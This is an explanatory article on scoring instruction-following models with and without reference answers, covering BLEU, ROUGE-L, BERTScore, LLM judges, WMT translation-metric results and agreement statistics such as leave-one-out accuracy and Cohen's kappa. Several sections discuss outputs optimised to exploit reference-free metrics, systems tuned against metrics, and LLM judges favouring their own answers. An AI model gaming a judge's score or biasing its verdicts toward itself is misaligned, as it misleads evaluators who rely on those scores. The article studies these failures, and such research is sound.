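# Reference-free evaluation of instruction-following models, and how it differs from reference-based scoring

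## What it means to score a response with or without a reference

An instruction-following model is a language model that tries to do what a user asks in ordinary language, such as answer a question or summarise a letter. After its first training, a language model only continues text. Developers get it to answer requests by training it further on many instructions paired with good responses, which is called instruction tuning, and often by training it again on people's choices between rival responses. *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (Lou, Zhang and Yin, 2023) explains that older systems, which learned from labelled examples, could handle new instances of one task, while an instruction-tuned model can also take on tasks it was not trained on.

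That breadth makes the models hard to grade. A spam filter's verdict can be checked against a stored label, but there is no single right answer to "Write a poem about tacos", an example in *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) of what people ask such models to do.

Researchers who want a number for the quality of a response have two options, and Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, write them as functions. Let $x$ be the instruction, together with any material that comes with it, and let $y$ be the model's response. Let $y^*$ be a reference, meaning an answer to the same instruction that exists beforehand and serves as the standard of comparison. Then:

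$$\text{reference-based: } M(x, y, y^*) \to \mathbb{R} \qquad\qquad \text{reference-free: } M(x, y) \to \mathbb{R}$$

The model does not have access to $y^*$ when it answers. Many reference-based metrics compare the response with $y^*$ without using $x$, so the same two texts would get the same score whatever the question was.

Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, define a reference as text "that can be considered to be correct", for instance because a person wrote or checked it. A reference that evaluators trust as correct is called a gold reference. Reference-based scoring uses a response's similarity to the reference as a proxy for quality. A reference-free score needs some other proxy, and its usefulness depends on how good that proxy is. People have to write a reference for each instruction, whereas a reference-free score works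 on new requests that have no reference. Developers can therefore also use it to pick the best of several responses before the user gets one, or as the reward in training.

### Comparing a response with a reference

Take the instruction "In one sentence, explain why people put salt on icy roads", with one reference and two responses:

- Reference: Salt lowers the freezing point of water, so the ice melts.
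- Response A: Brine stays liquid in colder weather than pure water does, which clears the road.
- Response B: Salt raises the freezing point of water, so the ice melts.

Response A is correct, though it shares almost no wording with the reference. Response B is identical to the reference except for one word, which reverses the meaning of the explanation.

Exact match, the simplest metric, gives 1 if the response and the reference are the same string (usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation) and 0 otherwise, so both responses get 0.

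BLEU, which IBM researchers introduced for machine translation, compares runs of one, two, three and four words. For each length, it calculates the share of runs in the response that also occur in the reference, matching each occurrence in the reference at most once. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, with a penalty for responses shorter than the reference. BLEU normally pools its counts over a whole test set, but it can also be calculated for one sentence. Response B shares 10 of its 11 words with the reference, 8 of its 10 pairs, 7 of its 9 triples and 6 of its 8 quadruples, so it scores 0.81. Response A shares only the words "water" and "the", and no pairs, so it scores 0. In *Machine Translation Evaluation*, Papineni (2002) acknowledged that a translation that shares no words with the references gets 0 "no matter how fluent or grammatical" it is. Papineni also wrote that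 translation has no single gold standard, and BLEU therefore accepts several references at once.

Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, proposed a family of metrics for summaries. The member called ROUGE-L finds the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed. With $m$ words in the reference and $n$ in the response, recall, precision and their combination are

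$$R = \frac{\text{LCS}}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{\text{LCS}}{n}, \qquad F = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R + \beta^2 P}$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of recall against precision. With $\beta = 1$ the last formula reduces to $2 \cdot \text{LCS}/(m+n)$.

The reference has 11 words. Response A has 14, and its longest common subsequence with the reference is the two words "water … the". So $R = 2/11 = 0.18$, $P = 2/14 = 0.14$ and $F = 4/25 = 0.16$. Response B has 11 words, ten of which appear in the reference in the same order, so $R$, $P$ and $F$ are all $10/11 = 0.91$. ROUGE-L therefore scores the wrong answer far higher than the right one. Using recall alone, as Lin did for the summarisation contests of the time, gives the same order.

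ROUGE-L does penalize some reversals of meaning. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The candidate "police kill the gunman" scores 0.75, while "the gunman kill police" scores only 0.5 because its words are in the wrong order. Response B reverses the meaning without changing the word order, so ROUGE-L deducts no more for "raises" in place of "lowers" than it would for "this" in place of "the".

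BERTScore replaces matching words with matching meanings, or tries to. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, start from a failure of the older metrics: against the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU gives "people like visiting places abroad" a higher score than "consumers prefer imported cars". Their metric runs both texts through BERT, a language model that turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. For every token of the reference it finds the response token whose vector points in the most similar direction, and averages those similarities to get recall. Precision is the same calculation starting from the response, and the final score combines the two. With $r_1, \dots, r_m$ for the vectors of the reference and $c_1, \dots, c_n$ for those of the response, all scaled to length one:

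$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j}\,(r_i \cdot c_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{i}\,(r_i \cdot c_j), \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

This would raise Response A's score, since the reference contains words related to "liquid" and "colder". Response B would probably still score higher. Ten of its eleven words have a near-perfect match in the reference, and "raises" and "lowers" appear in such similar sentences that their vectors tend to be close together.

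Adding more references would only partly help, because ROUGE-L uses a response's highest score against any of them. A second reference that mentioned brine would raise response A's score, but no added reference could lower response B's 0.91.

### How references lost ground

As late as 2022, measuring overlap with a reference was a normal way to grade instruction following. Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of about 1,600 tasks, scored models by ROUGE-L. This was tolerable while the tasks came from traditional language-processing research and many of the expected outputs were short, such as a label, a name, or a rewritten sentence.

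Chat assistants then made long answers the norm, and the metrics gave answers lower scores for being long. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (Adlakha et al., 2023) compared exact match and F1 with human judgements of the same answers. F1 is similar to ROUGE-L but counts shared words in any order. In 60.81% of the cases where F1 failed a good answer, the answer was simply more elaborate than the reference. In another 10.81%, the question was open-ended and the model gave a correct answer that was missing from the references. BERTScore tracked the human judgements of correctness even less closely than F1 did.

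The salted road example shows the arithmetic behind the first figure. Suppose a response copies the 11-word reference exactly and adds 39 words, all true. Its recall is perfect, but its precision is 11/50, so $F$ falls to 0.36, while Response B, which is short and false, still scores 0.91.

*How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026), a paper on question answering, cites earlier work in which overlap metrics underestimated the accuracy of modern models by more than 50%. It proposes eight classes of correctness in place of a single number. One class is for correct answers that say more than necessary, and another is for correct answers that include invented facts. An overlap score doesn't distinguish between these two because it counts every extra word the same way, whether or not it is true.

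Lou and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which is that most real user requests have no reference answer, so there is nothing to compute overlap with. People can judge the responses instead, which is more reliable but slow, expensive and hard to reproduce. In 2023 two benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, used GPT-4, then the strongest model available, as the judge. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn conversations and AlpacaEval has 805 single instructions (Wu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024, *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*). Both reported that GPT-4's verdicts were close to people's, and the method spread quickly, as did complaints about it. Lou and colleagues' survey already noted that GPT-4 favoured longer responses.

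### Prompting a judge with and without a reference

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare responses. *REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) splits a judge into the base model and the protocol, which is the prompt or series of prompts given to the model. Changing either one gives a different judge, so "GPT-4 as judge" is an incomplete description of a method unless the protocol is also specified.

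A pointwise judge grades one response alone. In MT-Bench, the judge reads the conversation and the response, writes an explanation, and then gives a score from 1 to 10. A pairwise judge reads an instruction and two responses and picks the better one, as in AlpacaEval. In AlpacaEval's second version, the judge names the winner with a single token. The win rate is weighted by the probabilities the judge assigns to the two possible tokens, so a narrow preference counts for less than a firm one. Pairwise judging introduces position bias, a tendency to favour a response because it comes first or second in the prompt. Liu and colleagues deal with this by running every comparison in both orders and averaging the accuracy.

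Either design can be used with or without a reference. To make a reference-guided judge, the evaluator pastes the reference into the prompt and tells the judge to consult it. For example, Prometheus, a model trained for grading, takes an instruction, a list of criteria, a response and a reference, and writes an explanation and a score from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues also use it as a reference-free judge by leaving the reference out. The base model and the scoring scale stay the same, and only the information in the prompt differs. Reference-based scoring therefore includes LLM judges that are given a reference answer, as well as the older overlap metrics.

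To rank response A above response B without a reference, a judge must know that salt lowers the freezing point of water, or work out that response B contradicts itself because a higher freezing point would make ice harder to melt. The judge must also know that brine is salt water, or response A will seem to ignore the question. And it must not be swayed by response B's smoother textbook phrasing.

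A reference-guided judge can score the response without knowledge of the chemistry. It has to compare meanings, recognising that "stays liquid in colder weather than pure water" means the same as "lowers the freezing point", and that "raises" contradicts "lowers". This still requires knowing what brine is. If the judge relies on shared phrases instead, it will make the same mistake as ROUGE-L.

A score based on a reference depends on whoever wrote the reference. If the writer had mistakenly typed "raises", a judge that followed the reference would prefer response B. Without a reference, the score depends on the judge's own knowledge, and a judge with basic knowledge of physics would rank the two responses correctly. Any recent model can score the road-salt question reliably with or without a reference. The choice matters for questions that the judge could not have answered correctly itself,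 and for requests that people could answer well in very different ways.

### Baselines, rubrics, sources, model-written answers and rules

Evaluators give judges many things besides the response, and papers sometimes use the term "reference" loosely for them. A workable test is to call a text a reference if it answers the same instruction as the response and the response earns credit for agreeing with it.

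A baseline output fails that test, although it is easy to mistake for a reference. A pairwise benchmark compares every model under test with the same fixed set of responses, which come from GPT-4 Turbo in AlpacaEval 2.0, an older GPT-4 in Arena-Hard, and Llama-3.1-405B in HREF. The judge therefore reads a third text alongside $x$ and $y$, which makes the formula look reference-based. But the baseline may be wrong, and a response gets credit for beating it, while a response identical to it should tie.

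HREF uses separate texts for the baseline and the reference. Each of its 4,258 instructions has a baseline response from Llama and a response written by a human expert, which the judge can consult as a reference. When Lyu and colleagues used the human texts as opponents instead, all four judge models strongly preferred the model-written responses. Lyu and colleagues suspect that the judges favored the style of machine-written text when they had to choose a winner. Yet for three of the four, verdicts had been closer to those of human annotators when the judges used the same kind of human text as a reference for comparing two other responses.

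A rubric lists the criteria for a good answer but does not supply one. For the salted road example, the criteria might be that the response gives a physical explanation, in one sentence, that a driver could follow. Response B meets all of them. Some rubrics split the request into yes-or-no questions, and in one method that Lou and colleagues describe, a model writes those questions from the instruction. Prometheus takes its rubric and its reference as separate inputs, and it is right to think of them as separate. The distinction is less clear when a rubric contains the solution. "The answer must state that salt lowers the freezing point" is formally a criterion, but it gives the judge the one fact it might have lacked. Good results with such a rubric are poor evidence that a judge can score responses without being given the answer.

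When a user asks for a summary of an article, the article is part of the instruction $x$, so a judge that reads it is still reference-free. Ito and colleagues call such material context. In InstruSum, a set of summarisation requests that Liu and colleagues use to test judges, the average instruction is about 1,150 words long because it includes the article, compared with fewer than 60 in their other three datasets. A source makes a reference-free judge's work easier because the judge can check claims against the text instead of relying on memory. However, Ito and colleagues point out that methods which compare a response with its source can test whether the response is faithful, but have trouble detecting wordiness, poor coherence or rudeness. The road question has no source, so the judge can rely only on its own knowledge.

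A reference written by a model is still a reference, because the judge treats it as an answer to agree with. It becomes a gold reference only if someone has grounds to trust it, usually from checking it. Researchers call unchecked references pseudo-references, and no human needs to write them. Wu and colleagues have a model produce 30 responses to one instruction, score each response using each of the others in turn as the reference, and keep the one with the highest average. A separate judge, Prometheus in their main experiments, does the scoring and also brings its own knowledge. The winner is the response that the judge finds most in agreement with the rest, which is a sensible choice if the model is usually right and a riskier one if it makes the same mistake most of the time. If the model mostly wrote that salt raises the freezing point, response B would tend to win unless the judge's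 own knowledge outweighed the references. Readers therefore need to know who wrote the reference to interpret an experiment that compares judging "with a reference" and "without".

The last case needs no judge. IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, consists of about 500 prompts with requirements that a short program can verify, such as a minimum word count or a keyword that must appear a certain number of times. The score depends only on the instruction and the response, so it has the form $M(x, y)$ and is reference-free. However, the program checks only these requirements. It could confirm that responses A and B are each one sentence long, as the instruction demands, and both would pass. Other automatic checks do use a reference. For example, a program that compares the last number in a worked solution with a stored result is an exact-match metric, and the stored result is its $y^*$.

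## The theoretical argument: a score without a reference is one model's opinion of another

The case against reference-free scoring starts from its formula, $M(x, y) \to \mathbb{R}$. Deutsch and colleagues point out that a model which writes responses can be described in the same way. Given an input, it can assign a score to any possible output, usually the output's probability, and a search procedure then looks for an output with a high score. With $\theta$ for the model's scoring function and $f_\theta$ for the model combined with an ideal search:

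$$\theta(x, y) \to \mathbb{R}, \qquad f_\theta(x) = \arg\max_{y}\, \theta(x, y)$$

Nothing stops a developer from putting the metric where the model was:

$$g_M(x) = \arg\max_{y}\, M(x, y)$$

So every reference-free metric $M$ defines a text generator, $g_M$, which outputs whatever text $M$ scores highest. No system can score higher than $g_M$ on that metric. Finding the highest-scoring text may take a lot of compute, but it requires only the input $x$, which every system under test already has. Deutsch and colleagues conclude that the winner of a contest scored by $M$ is known in advance, and that entrants improve their scores by getting better at searching for high-scoring text.

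Two more claims follow less strictly. If the output of $g_M$ is the ideal, systems that write like $g_M$ should score well, so the metric favours models similar to its own. A response better than $g_M$'s must also differ from it and may lose points for the difference, so human writing could rank below machine output.

A reference-based metric such as ROUGE-L also has a best possible output, the reference itself, but a system can't search for it because $y^*$ is hidden while the system is answering. This protection is incomplete because a system can still guess at $y^*$. Wu and colleagues' method of choosing among 30 responses, for example, in effect treats the system's other answers as such guesses. Deutsch and colleagues accept this, but reply that such a system only approximates the reference-based score, whereas it can optimise a reference-free score exactly.

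The argument has a gap, though. Its premise holds for any function of $x$ and $y$, including a perfect one. A judge that gave every response the score it deserved would also define a generator, one that would write the best possible responses. The harm therefore comes from the metric's errors, not from its equivalence to a generator, and we need experiments to measure those errors.

### Optimising three metrics

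Deutsch and colleagues tested three reference-free metrics. For translation, they used the systems entered in a 2019 contest at WMT, the annual machine translation conference, with 10 to 20 systems in each of 18 language pairs. For summarisation, they used two collections of news summaries, SummEval (16 models) and REALSumm (25 models).

Prism-src scores a translation by its average log-probability under a multilingual translation model. Because that model can also generate translations, an ordinary search with it finds a translation close to the metric's maximum. These translations got the highest Prism-src scores in every language pair, but scored only about average on BLEURT, a reference-based metric trained on human ratings. One German sentence says that a man isn't ill and just has a bad hangover. The German word for hangover, *Kater*, also means "cat", and the optimised translation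 says the man has "only one powerful cat". It scores −0.4 on Prism-src, higher than the correct human translation, which scores −1.6.

COMET-QE is a model trained to predict human ratings from the source and the translation. It has no efficient way to search for the best-scoring translation, so Deutsch and colleagues had a strong Facebook translation system produce a list of candidates and kept the one that COMET-QE scored highest. The chosen translations scored 0.478 on German to English, compared with 0.347 for the best system in the contest.

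QuestEval generates questions about an article and its summary, and checks whether the answers found in one text match those in the other. Deutsch and colleagues built summaries to score well on it by repeatedly adding whichever sentence of the article raised the score most. These summaries scored higher on QuestEval than those of every model in both collections. On REALSumm, they were among the worst according to ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs shared with the reference.

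Deutsch and colleagues scored the human references as if they were system outputs, and the references did poorly. In German-to-English translation, only one system had a lower Prism-src score than the human translation. Nearly all the summarisation models beat the human summaries on QuestEval. COMET-QE was less biased against human references, which Deutsch and colleagues attribute to its training on human ratings, including some of human translations. Prism-src and part of QuestEval were trained on the same kind of data as the systems they scored, and models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes.

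Deutsch and colleagues also tested the claim that metrics favour models like their own. They used each metric's optimised outputs as pseudo-references and measured how similar every system's outputs were to them. With the similarity measure that worked best, the average correlation across systems between this similarity and the reference-free score was 0.95 for Prism-src, 0.92 for COMET-QE and 0.88 for QuestEval. With BLEURT as the measure, the Prism-src average falls to 0.86, and the correlation for French to German is only 0.16.

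The experiments show convincingly that a simple search can raise these scores. The evidence that quality didn't also rise is weaker, because nobody rated the optimised outputs. Deutsch and colleagues relied on reference-based metrics, the kind they were defending, and they list this as a limitation.

Their advice was to use reference-free metrics to diagnose how a model behaves, to stop using them to decide which model is better, and to put the effort into collecting references. Evaluators can't always follow this advice. The organisers of WMT's 2025 translation contest had no reference translations for Marathi, so their *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) had to rely on reference-free metrics for that language.

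### Checking an answer and writing one

Checking an answer is often easier than writing one. Most people can tell that a joke is funny without being able to write it, and anyone can check whether a poem's lines begin with the letters of a given name. Deutsch and colleagues hold that a metric's ability to evaluate is limited by the quality of its own best output, which would be true if recognising a good answer required the ability to write one.

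Ito and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Agrawal and colleagues, in which a translation model used as an evaluator correctly ranked models that translated better than it did. The study found no link between how closely a system's output resembled the evaluator's own and whether the evaluator ranked that system too high. Deutsch and colleagues reply that their own correlations show a bias toward similar output, and that Agrawal and colleagues only failed to find it harming the rankings. Both can be right because a metric that gives similar output higher scores will still rank systems correctly if the best translators are also the most similar to the metric's model.

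A judge can also be useful even if its highest-scoring output is nonsense, because to rank a set of ordinary responses it only has to put those responses in the right order. The nonsense becomes a problem once someone searches for high scores, by choosing among many samples or, more forcefully, by training a model to maximize the judge's score.

### Human references are no longer the best translations

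In 2022 it was reasonable to treat a low score for human writing as a sign of a biased metric. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined how human references ranked against machine translations when WMT's professional annotators marked errors in both. A human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. That year, the Japanese to Chinese reference came second, the English to Spanish one eighth, and the two English to German references sixth and ninth. Annotators found errors in 19% to 87% of the reference segments (sentences or short passages), depending on the language pair.

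This weakens the fourth part of Deutsch and colleagues' argument, since a metric that ranks a machine translation above the human one may now be right. It also means that a reference can mislead. Kim and colleagues deliberately corrupted good references and rescored the same translations against them. One corruption replaced names, changing a painting by Vicente Siso to one by Pablo Picasso. Even the two most robust metrics, MetricX-24-XXL and XCOMET-XXL, gave a translation a higher score against the corrupted reference in 23% and 27% of segments. For chrF, which counts shared runs of characters, the figure was 98%, with an average rise of 43 points out of 100. Changed names alone can hardly explain such a large rise. GPT-5.5 produced the corrupted references and may have reworded more than the names, so the chrF result is doubtful.

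### Information that the judge does not have

Deutsch and colleagues' argument is about what a metric rewards. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, are concerned with what a judge can detect. They rely on the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that processing data can't add information about where the data came from. Let $A$ be whether a response is acceptable, $V$ the judge's verdict, and $K$ whatever the judge learned in training. The judge computes $V$ from $x$, $y$ and $K$, so

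$$I(A; V) \le I(A;\, x, y, K)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity tells you about another. However capable the judge is, its verdict can't be more informative than its input and its knowledge together.

Kumar and colleagues give an example in which a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't give enough information to determine the cost, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs, but flagged the error when it was also given the passages. The same answer would have been correct if the passages hadn't mentioned cost, and a judge without the passages has identical input in both cases. General knowledge of building costs is little help, because the answer was a claim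 about what those passages contained.

The passages are part of $x$, so this example shows that the judge should be given the whole input. What a reference adds depends on the question. The answer to an arithmetic problem follows from $x$, so a sufficiently skilled judge could work out anything the reference contains. The effect of salt on ice isn't in $x$, but it is in $K$ for any recent model. The result of yesterday's football match may be in neither, in which case even a highly skilled judge needs a reference. Better models therefore need references for fewer questions, but they will always need them for some.

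Kumar and colleagues measured how much judges gained from seeing the source, but they didn't estimate any information-theoretic quantities. They also don't claim to have found a limit on what a judge without the source can achieve.

$K$ also connects this argument to the earlier one. If the judge and the model under test learned from the same mistaken web pages, the judge will tend to miss the same errors that the model tends to make. A reference written by someone who knows the subject removes this correlation between the judge's errors and the model's.

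### Does the argument apply to LLM judges?

An LLM judge without a reference is a function of $x$ and $y$, so the formal part of the argument applies to it. Giving a pairwise judge a baseline output doesn't change this, because the baseline usually comes from a model that anyone can run, so it offers none of the protection of a hidden reference.

The claim that the winner is already known is much weaker for a prompted judge. Prism-src by definition gives its highest score to the text its model is most likely to write. A prompted judge is instead prompted to rate quality, and the response the same model would write need not be the one it would rate highest. There is also no efficient way to search for the top-rated response, although developers can generate many responses and keep the one rated highest.

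WMT's 2025 evaluation task included both likelihood metrics and prompted judges. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 evaluators with human ratings. One of them, UvA-MT, scored translations by their likelihood under a version of Google's Gemma 3 12B. The same model had entered the translation contest, so some of the translations it scored were its own. In comparisons between whole translation systems, its agreement with human ratings was 0.466. A control that scored translations without reading them reached 0.509, and GPT-4.1, prompted for a score, reached 0.849. GPT-4.1 is a stronger model than Gemma 3 12B, so the scoring method can't account for the whole gap, but prompting a model for a score is clearly not equivalent to measuring likelihood.

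The remaining claim is that judges favour models like themselves. Researchers call a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs self-preference. It is hard to measure because a strong model may be right to rank its own answers first. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews ways to distinguish self-preference from accurate judgement, such as using tasks with checkable answers.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, holds the answer fixed instead, comparing the rank a judge gives its own answer with the rank outside judges give it. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outsiders did, even though the judges weren't told which model had written what. Answers from other models in the judge's family got about the same advantage. Showing the judges the models' names reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding names does little to prevent it. But *Self- and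 Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that, in another setting, labelling responses as the judge's own or as another model's shifts the judge's verdicts in both directions.

One proposed cause of self-preference is familiarity. A judge may give higher scores to text it finds predictable, which would make it behave a little like Prism-src. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tests this by comparing a judge's own outputs with other models' outputs that are about equally predictable to it. If familiarity were the whole cause, the self-preference ratio would fall to 1. The ratio among the most predictable outputs was 1.03 on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, but 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The comparison is unreliable for less predictable outputs because few of them were the judge's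 own. The ratio reached 1.88 on LiveCodeBench for outputs the judge correctly identified as its own. Self-preference also grew with response length on both benchmarks, perhaps because long responses are harder to evaluate.

Rubrics don't seem to solve the problem. Judges in the rubric-based study showed the bias while applying written criteria, and removing the rubric in the medical study made no difference. Choosing a judge from another developer should reduce the bias more, but not eliminate it, because *Who Judges Matters* also cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, regardless of family.

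So one part of Deutsch and colleagues' argument applies to current judges. These studies establish a consistent bias, which matters most when two models are close in quality and one of them is related to the judge. They don't show that judges mostly rank models wrongly.

### Translation metrics with and without references in 2025 and 2026

Translation is the best place to see how much a reference helps, because WMT collects new human ratings every year and some developers enter the same metric with and without a reference. The table gives results from Lavie and colleagues for the 14 language pairs that had references. The system-level figure measures agreement with people about which of two translation systems is better, and the segment-level figure does the same for two translations of the same passage. Higher is better for both.

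| Evaluator | Reference | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | no | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER (OpenAI's o3, prompted) | yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER | no | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| YiSi-1 (similar to BERTScore) | yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| MetricX-25 (trained on human ratings) | yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25 | no | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| COMET-22 (trained on human ratings) | yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
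| COMETKiwi-22 (its reference-free counterpart) | no | 0.526 | 0.484 |

The version with a reference did better in all three pairs. The gap is widest for the COMET models, which date from 2022, and narrow at system level for TASER. GPT-4.1 led the system-level ranking without a reference, so one model's scores for other models can agree well with people's. On single passages, it did worse than YiSi-1 and even chrF.

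Much of TASER's apparent gain from references may come from something else. Two other language pairs had no references, yet the version of TASER labelled as using them still beat the other one there, by 0.738 to 0.710 at system level and 0.528 to 0.493 at segment level. The two versions must therefore differ in some other way.

Lavie and colleagues also compared language pairs with good and poor references. As one would expect, the system-level agreement of YiSi-1, chrF and similar metrics was about 0.15 lower where the references were poor. Agreement was 0.11 to 0.20 higher for several reference-free judges on those pairs, but this may have more to do with the languages than with the references. The pairs with good references included English to Estonian and English to Icelandic, while those with poor references were for translation into Russian, Chinese and German, which language models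 handle better.

Some teams had tuned their translation systems against automatic metrics. When Lavie and colleagues removed the systems that might have done this, MetricX-25's system-level agreement rose from 0.681 to 0.747 without a reference, but only from 0.727 to 0.749 with one. The larger rise without a reference fits the theory, but COMET-22, which uses a reference, also rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while GPT-4.1 and chrF barely changed. Hiding the test references didn't fully protect COMET-22, presumably because a system can learn from other texts what kinds of translation a metric scores highly.

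Trained metrics have particular trouble telling good translations apart. *In the Blind* (2026) examined three of them on the 2025 translations and found that they agreed with people on only 56% to 58% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. When only the top-rated translation of each paragraph was included, the correlation with human ratings was 0.495 for MetricX but only 0.071 for CometKiwi.

By 2026, prompted judges had taken the lead on single passages as well. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2026) reprints results from that year's WMT task for eight translation directions. Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, both without references, scored 0.736 and 0.735 at segment level, against 0.610 for COMET-22 and 0.601 for chrF. At system level they scored 0.924 and 0.920, against 0.890 for chrF. The task used a different segment-level measure from the year before, so better models may not be the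 only reason for the reversal. A reference-free judge built on the older Llama 3.3 70B scored only 0.510 at segment level, and COMETKiwi-22 came last with 0.426, so the strength of the underlying model evidently matters a great deal. The published comparison doesn't include versions of the two leaders with a reference, so it is unknown whether one would have improved them.

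## How agreement with human judgement is measured

On open-ended requests, neither a reference-free judge nor the researchers evaluating it have a correct answer to compare against. The best evidence that one poem about tacos is better than another is that people prefer it. In what they call meta-evaluation, researchers therefore collect human verdicts on a sample of responses and treat them as the standard the judge should match, much as a reference-based metric treats a gold reference.

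Meta-evaluation requires some of the human labour that the judge was supposed to save. Huidrom and Belz (2025) point out in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* that judges often correlate remarkably well with people but sometimes don't, for unclear reasons, so nobody can tell which case applies without comparing them. Evaluators save labour by checking the judge on a sample and then using it on everything else.

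Human verdicts also vary, unlike a fixed reference. Two careful readers can prefer different poems, and many of the statistics below are designed to account for such disagreement.

### The steps of a validation study

In the HREF study, for example, Lyu and colleagues began with 438 instructions in 11 categories, from brainstorming to reading numbers off a table. For each instruction, they took responses from four of 32 models and paired each one with the response of the same baseline model, which made 1,752 pairs. They chose two responses that were longer than the baseline's and two that were shorter, so that length would not be confused with quality.

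To recruit the human panel whose judgments serve as the standard, Lyu and colleagues tested 50 candidates on ten easy pairs of responses and hired 16 who got at least nine right. Every pair in the set received four labels. The annotators saw the instruction and the two responses in random order, but not the human-written reference, and they could declare a tie. Each label took about three minutes, so the whole set took about 350 hours and cost about $5,600 at $16 an hour.

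The judge then compares the same pairs, ideally in both orders to control for position bias. If it picks the same response both times, that response wins. If it picks whichever came first, the evaluator can record a tie, give each response half a win, or average the accuracy of the two runs.

Evaluators also need a rule for pairs that human annotators label as ties. Some drop those pairs, some treat "tie" as a third label that the judge must also choose, and some give half credit. Only 4.9% of the labels in HREF were ties, so the rule matters little there, but it matters a lot on MT-Bench, as shown below.

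With $h_i$ for the human verdict on pair $i$, $j_i$ for the judge's verdict and $N$ pairs, the simplest measure is pairwise accuracy, also called exact match or raw agreement:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,j_i = h_i\,]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. When each pair has $K$ human labels, $h_i$ is usually the majority label. Lyu and colleagues instead use leave-one-out agreement, which compares the judge with the most common label among $K-1$ annotators and averages over the $K$ ways of leaving one out:

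$$\text{LOO}_{\text{judge}} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\big[\,j_i = \text{mode}(h_{i,-k})\,\big]$$

Replacing $j_i$ with the left-out label $h_{ik}$ gives the corresponding figure for people. Each annotator is then tested in the same way as the judge, on predicting the majority label of three other people.

Suppose four annotators label a pair A, A, A and B. A judge that picks A matches the majority of the remaining three whichever label is left out, so it scores 100%, while the annotators average 75%. If the labels are A, A, B and B, the judge scores 50%, and each annotator scores 0% because the other three mostly chose the other label. A judge that always sided with the majority would therefore score well above the typical annotator. In HREF, annotators scored 67.0% and random guessing scored 48.2%. "Human-level" is a modest standard here, because a judge that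 scores 67% is only about as good as one annotator at predicting what three others prefer.

The last step is a confidence interval. For an accuracy $p$ on $N$ independent pairs, the usual 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

With 1,752 pairs and an accuracy of 67%, the 95% margin of error is ±2.2 points. But HREF has four pairs per instruction, all with the same baseline response, and a judge that misreads the instruction may get all four wrong. If the judge always got all four right or all four wrong, the study would in effect have only 438 pairs, and the margin would be ±4.4 points. A clustered bootstrap accounts for this dependence. It draws instructions at random with replacement, keeping each instruction's four pairs together, and recalculates the agreement. It repeats this a thousand times or more and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

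*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much the clustering of verdicts within questions can affect the confidence interval for a judge's error rate. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked answers to science questions against ten-point checklists and made 85 errors in 1,800 verdicts, or 4.7%. Resampling whole questions gives an interval of 2.6% to 6.9%. Treating the verdicts as independent would have given an interval less than half as wide, from 3.7% to 5.7%.

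### Accuracy and Cohen's kappa

Suppose that a person and a judge each compare models X and Y on 100 instructions, with these results:

| | Judge prefers X | Judge prefers Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human prefers X | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Human prefers Y | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The two agree on 72 + 7 = 79 pairs, so the accuracy is 79%. This is slightly lower than the 80% that a program would score by always answering X.

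Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected if the two raters kept their overall preferences but chose independently on each pair:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here the human picks X 80% of the time and the judge 85%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.79 - 0.71}{1 - 0.71} = 0.28$$

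The judge's kappa is just over 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The program that always answers X agrees with the human 80% of the time, but chance agreement is also 80%, so its kappa is 0. If the human and the judge had each preferred X and Y equally often, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the judge's 79% accuracy would have given a kappa of 0.58.

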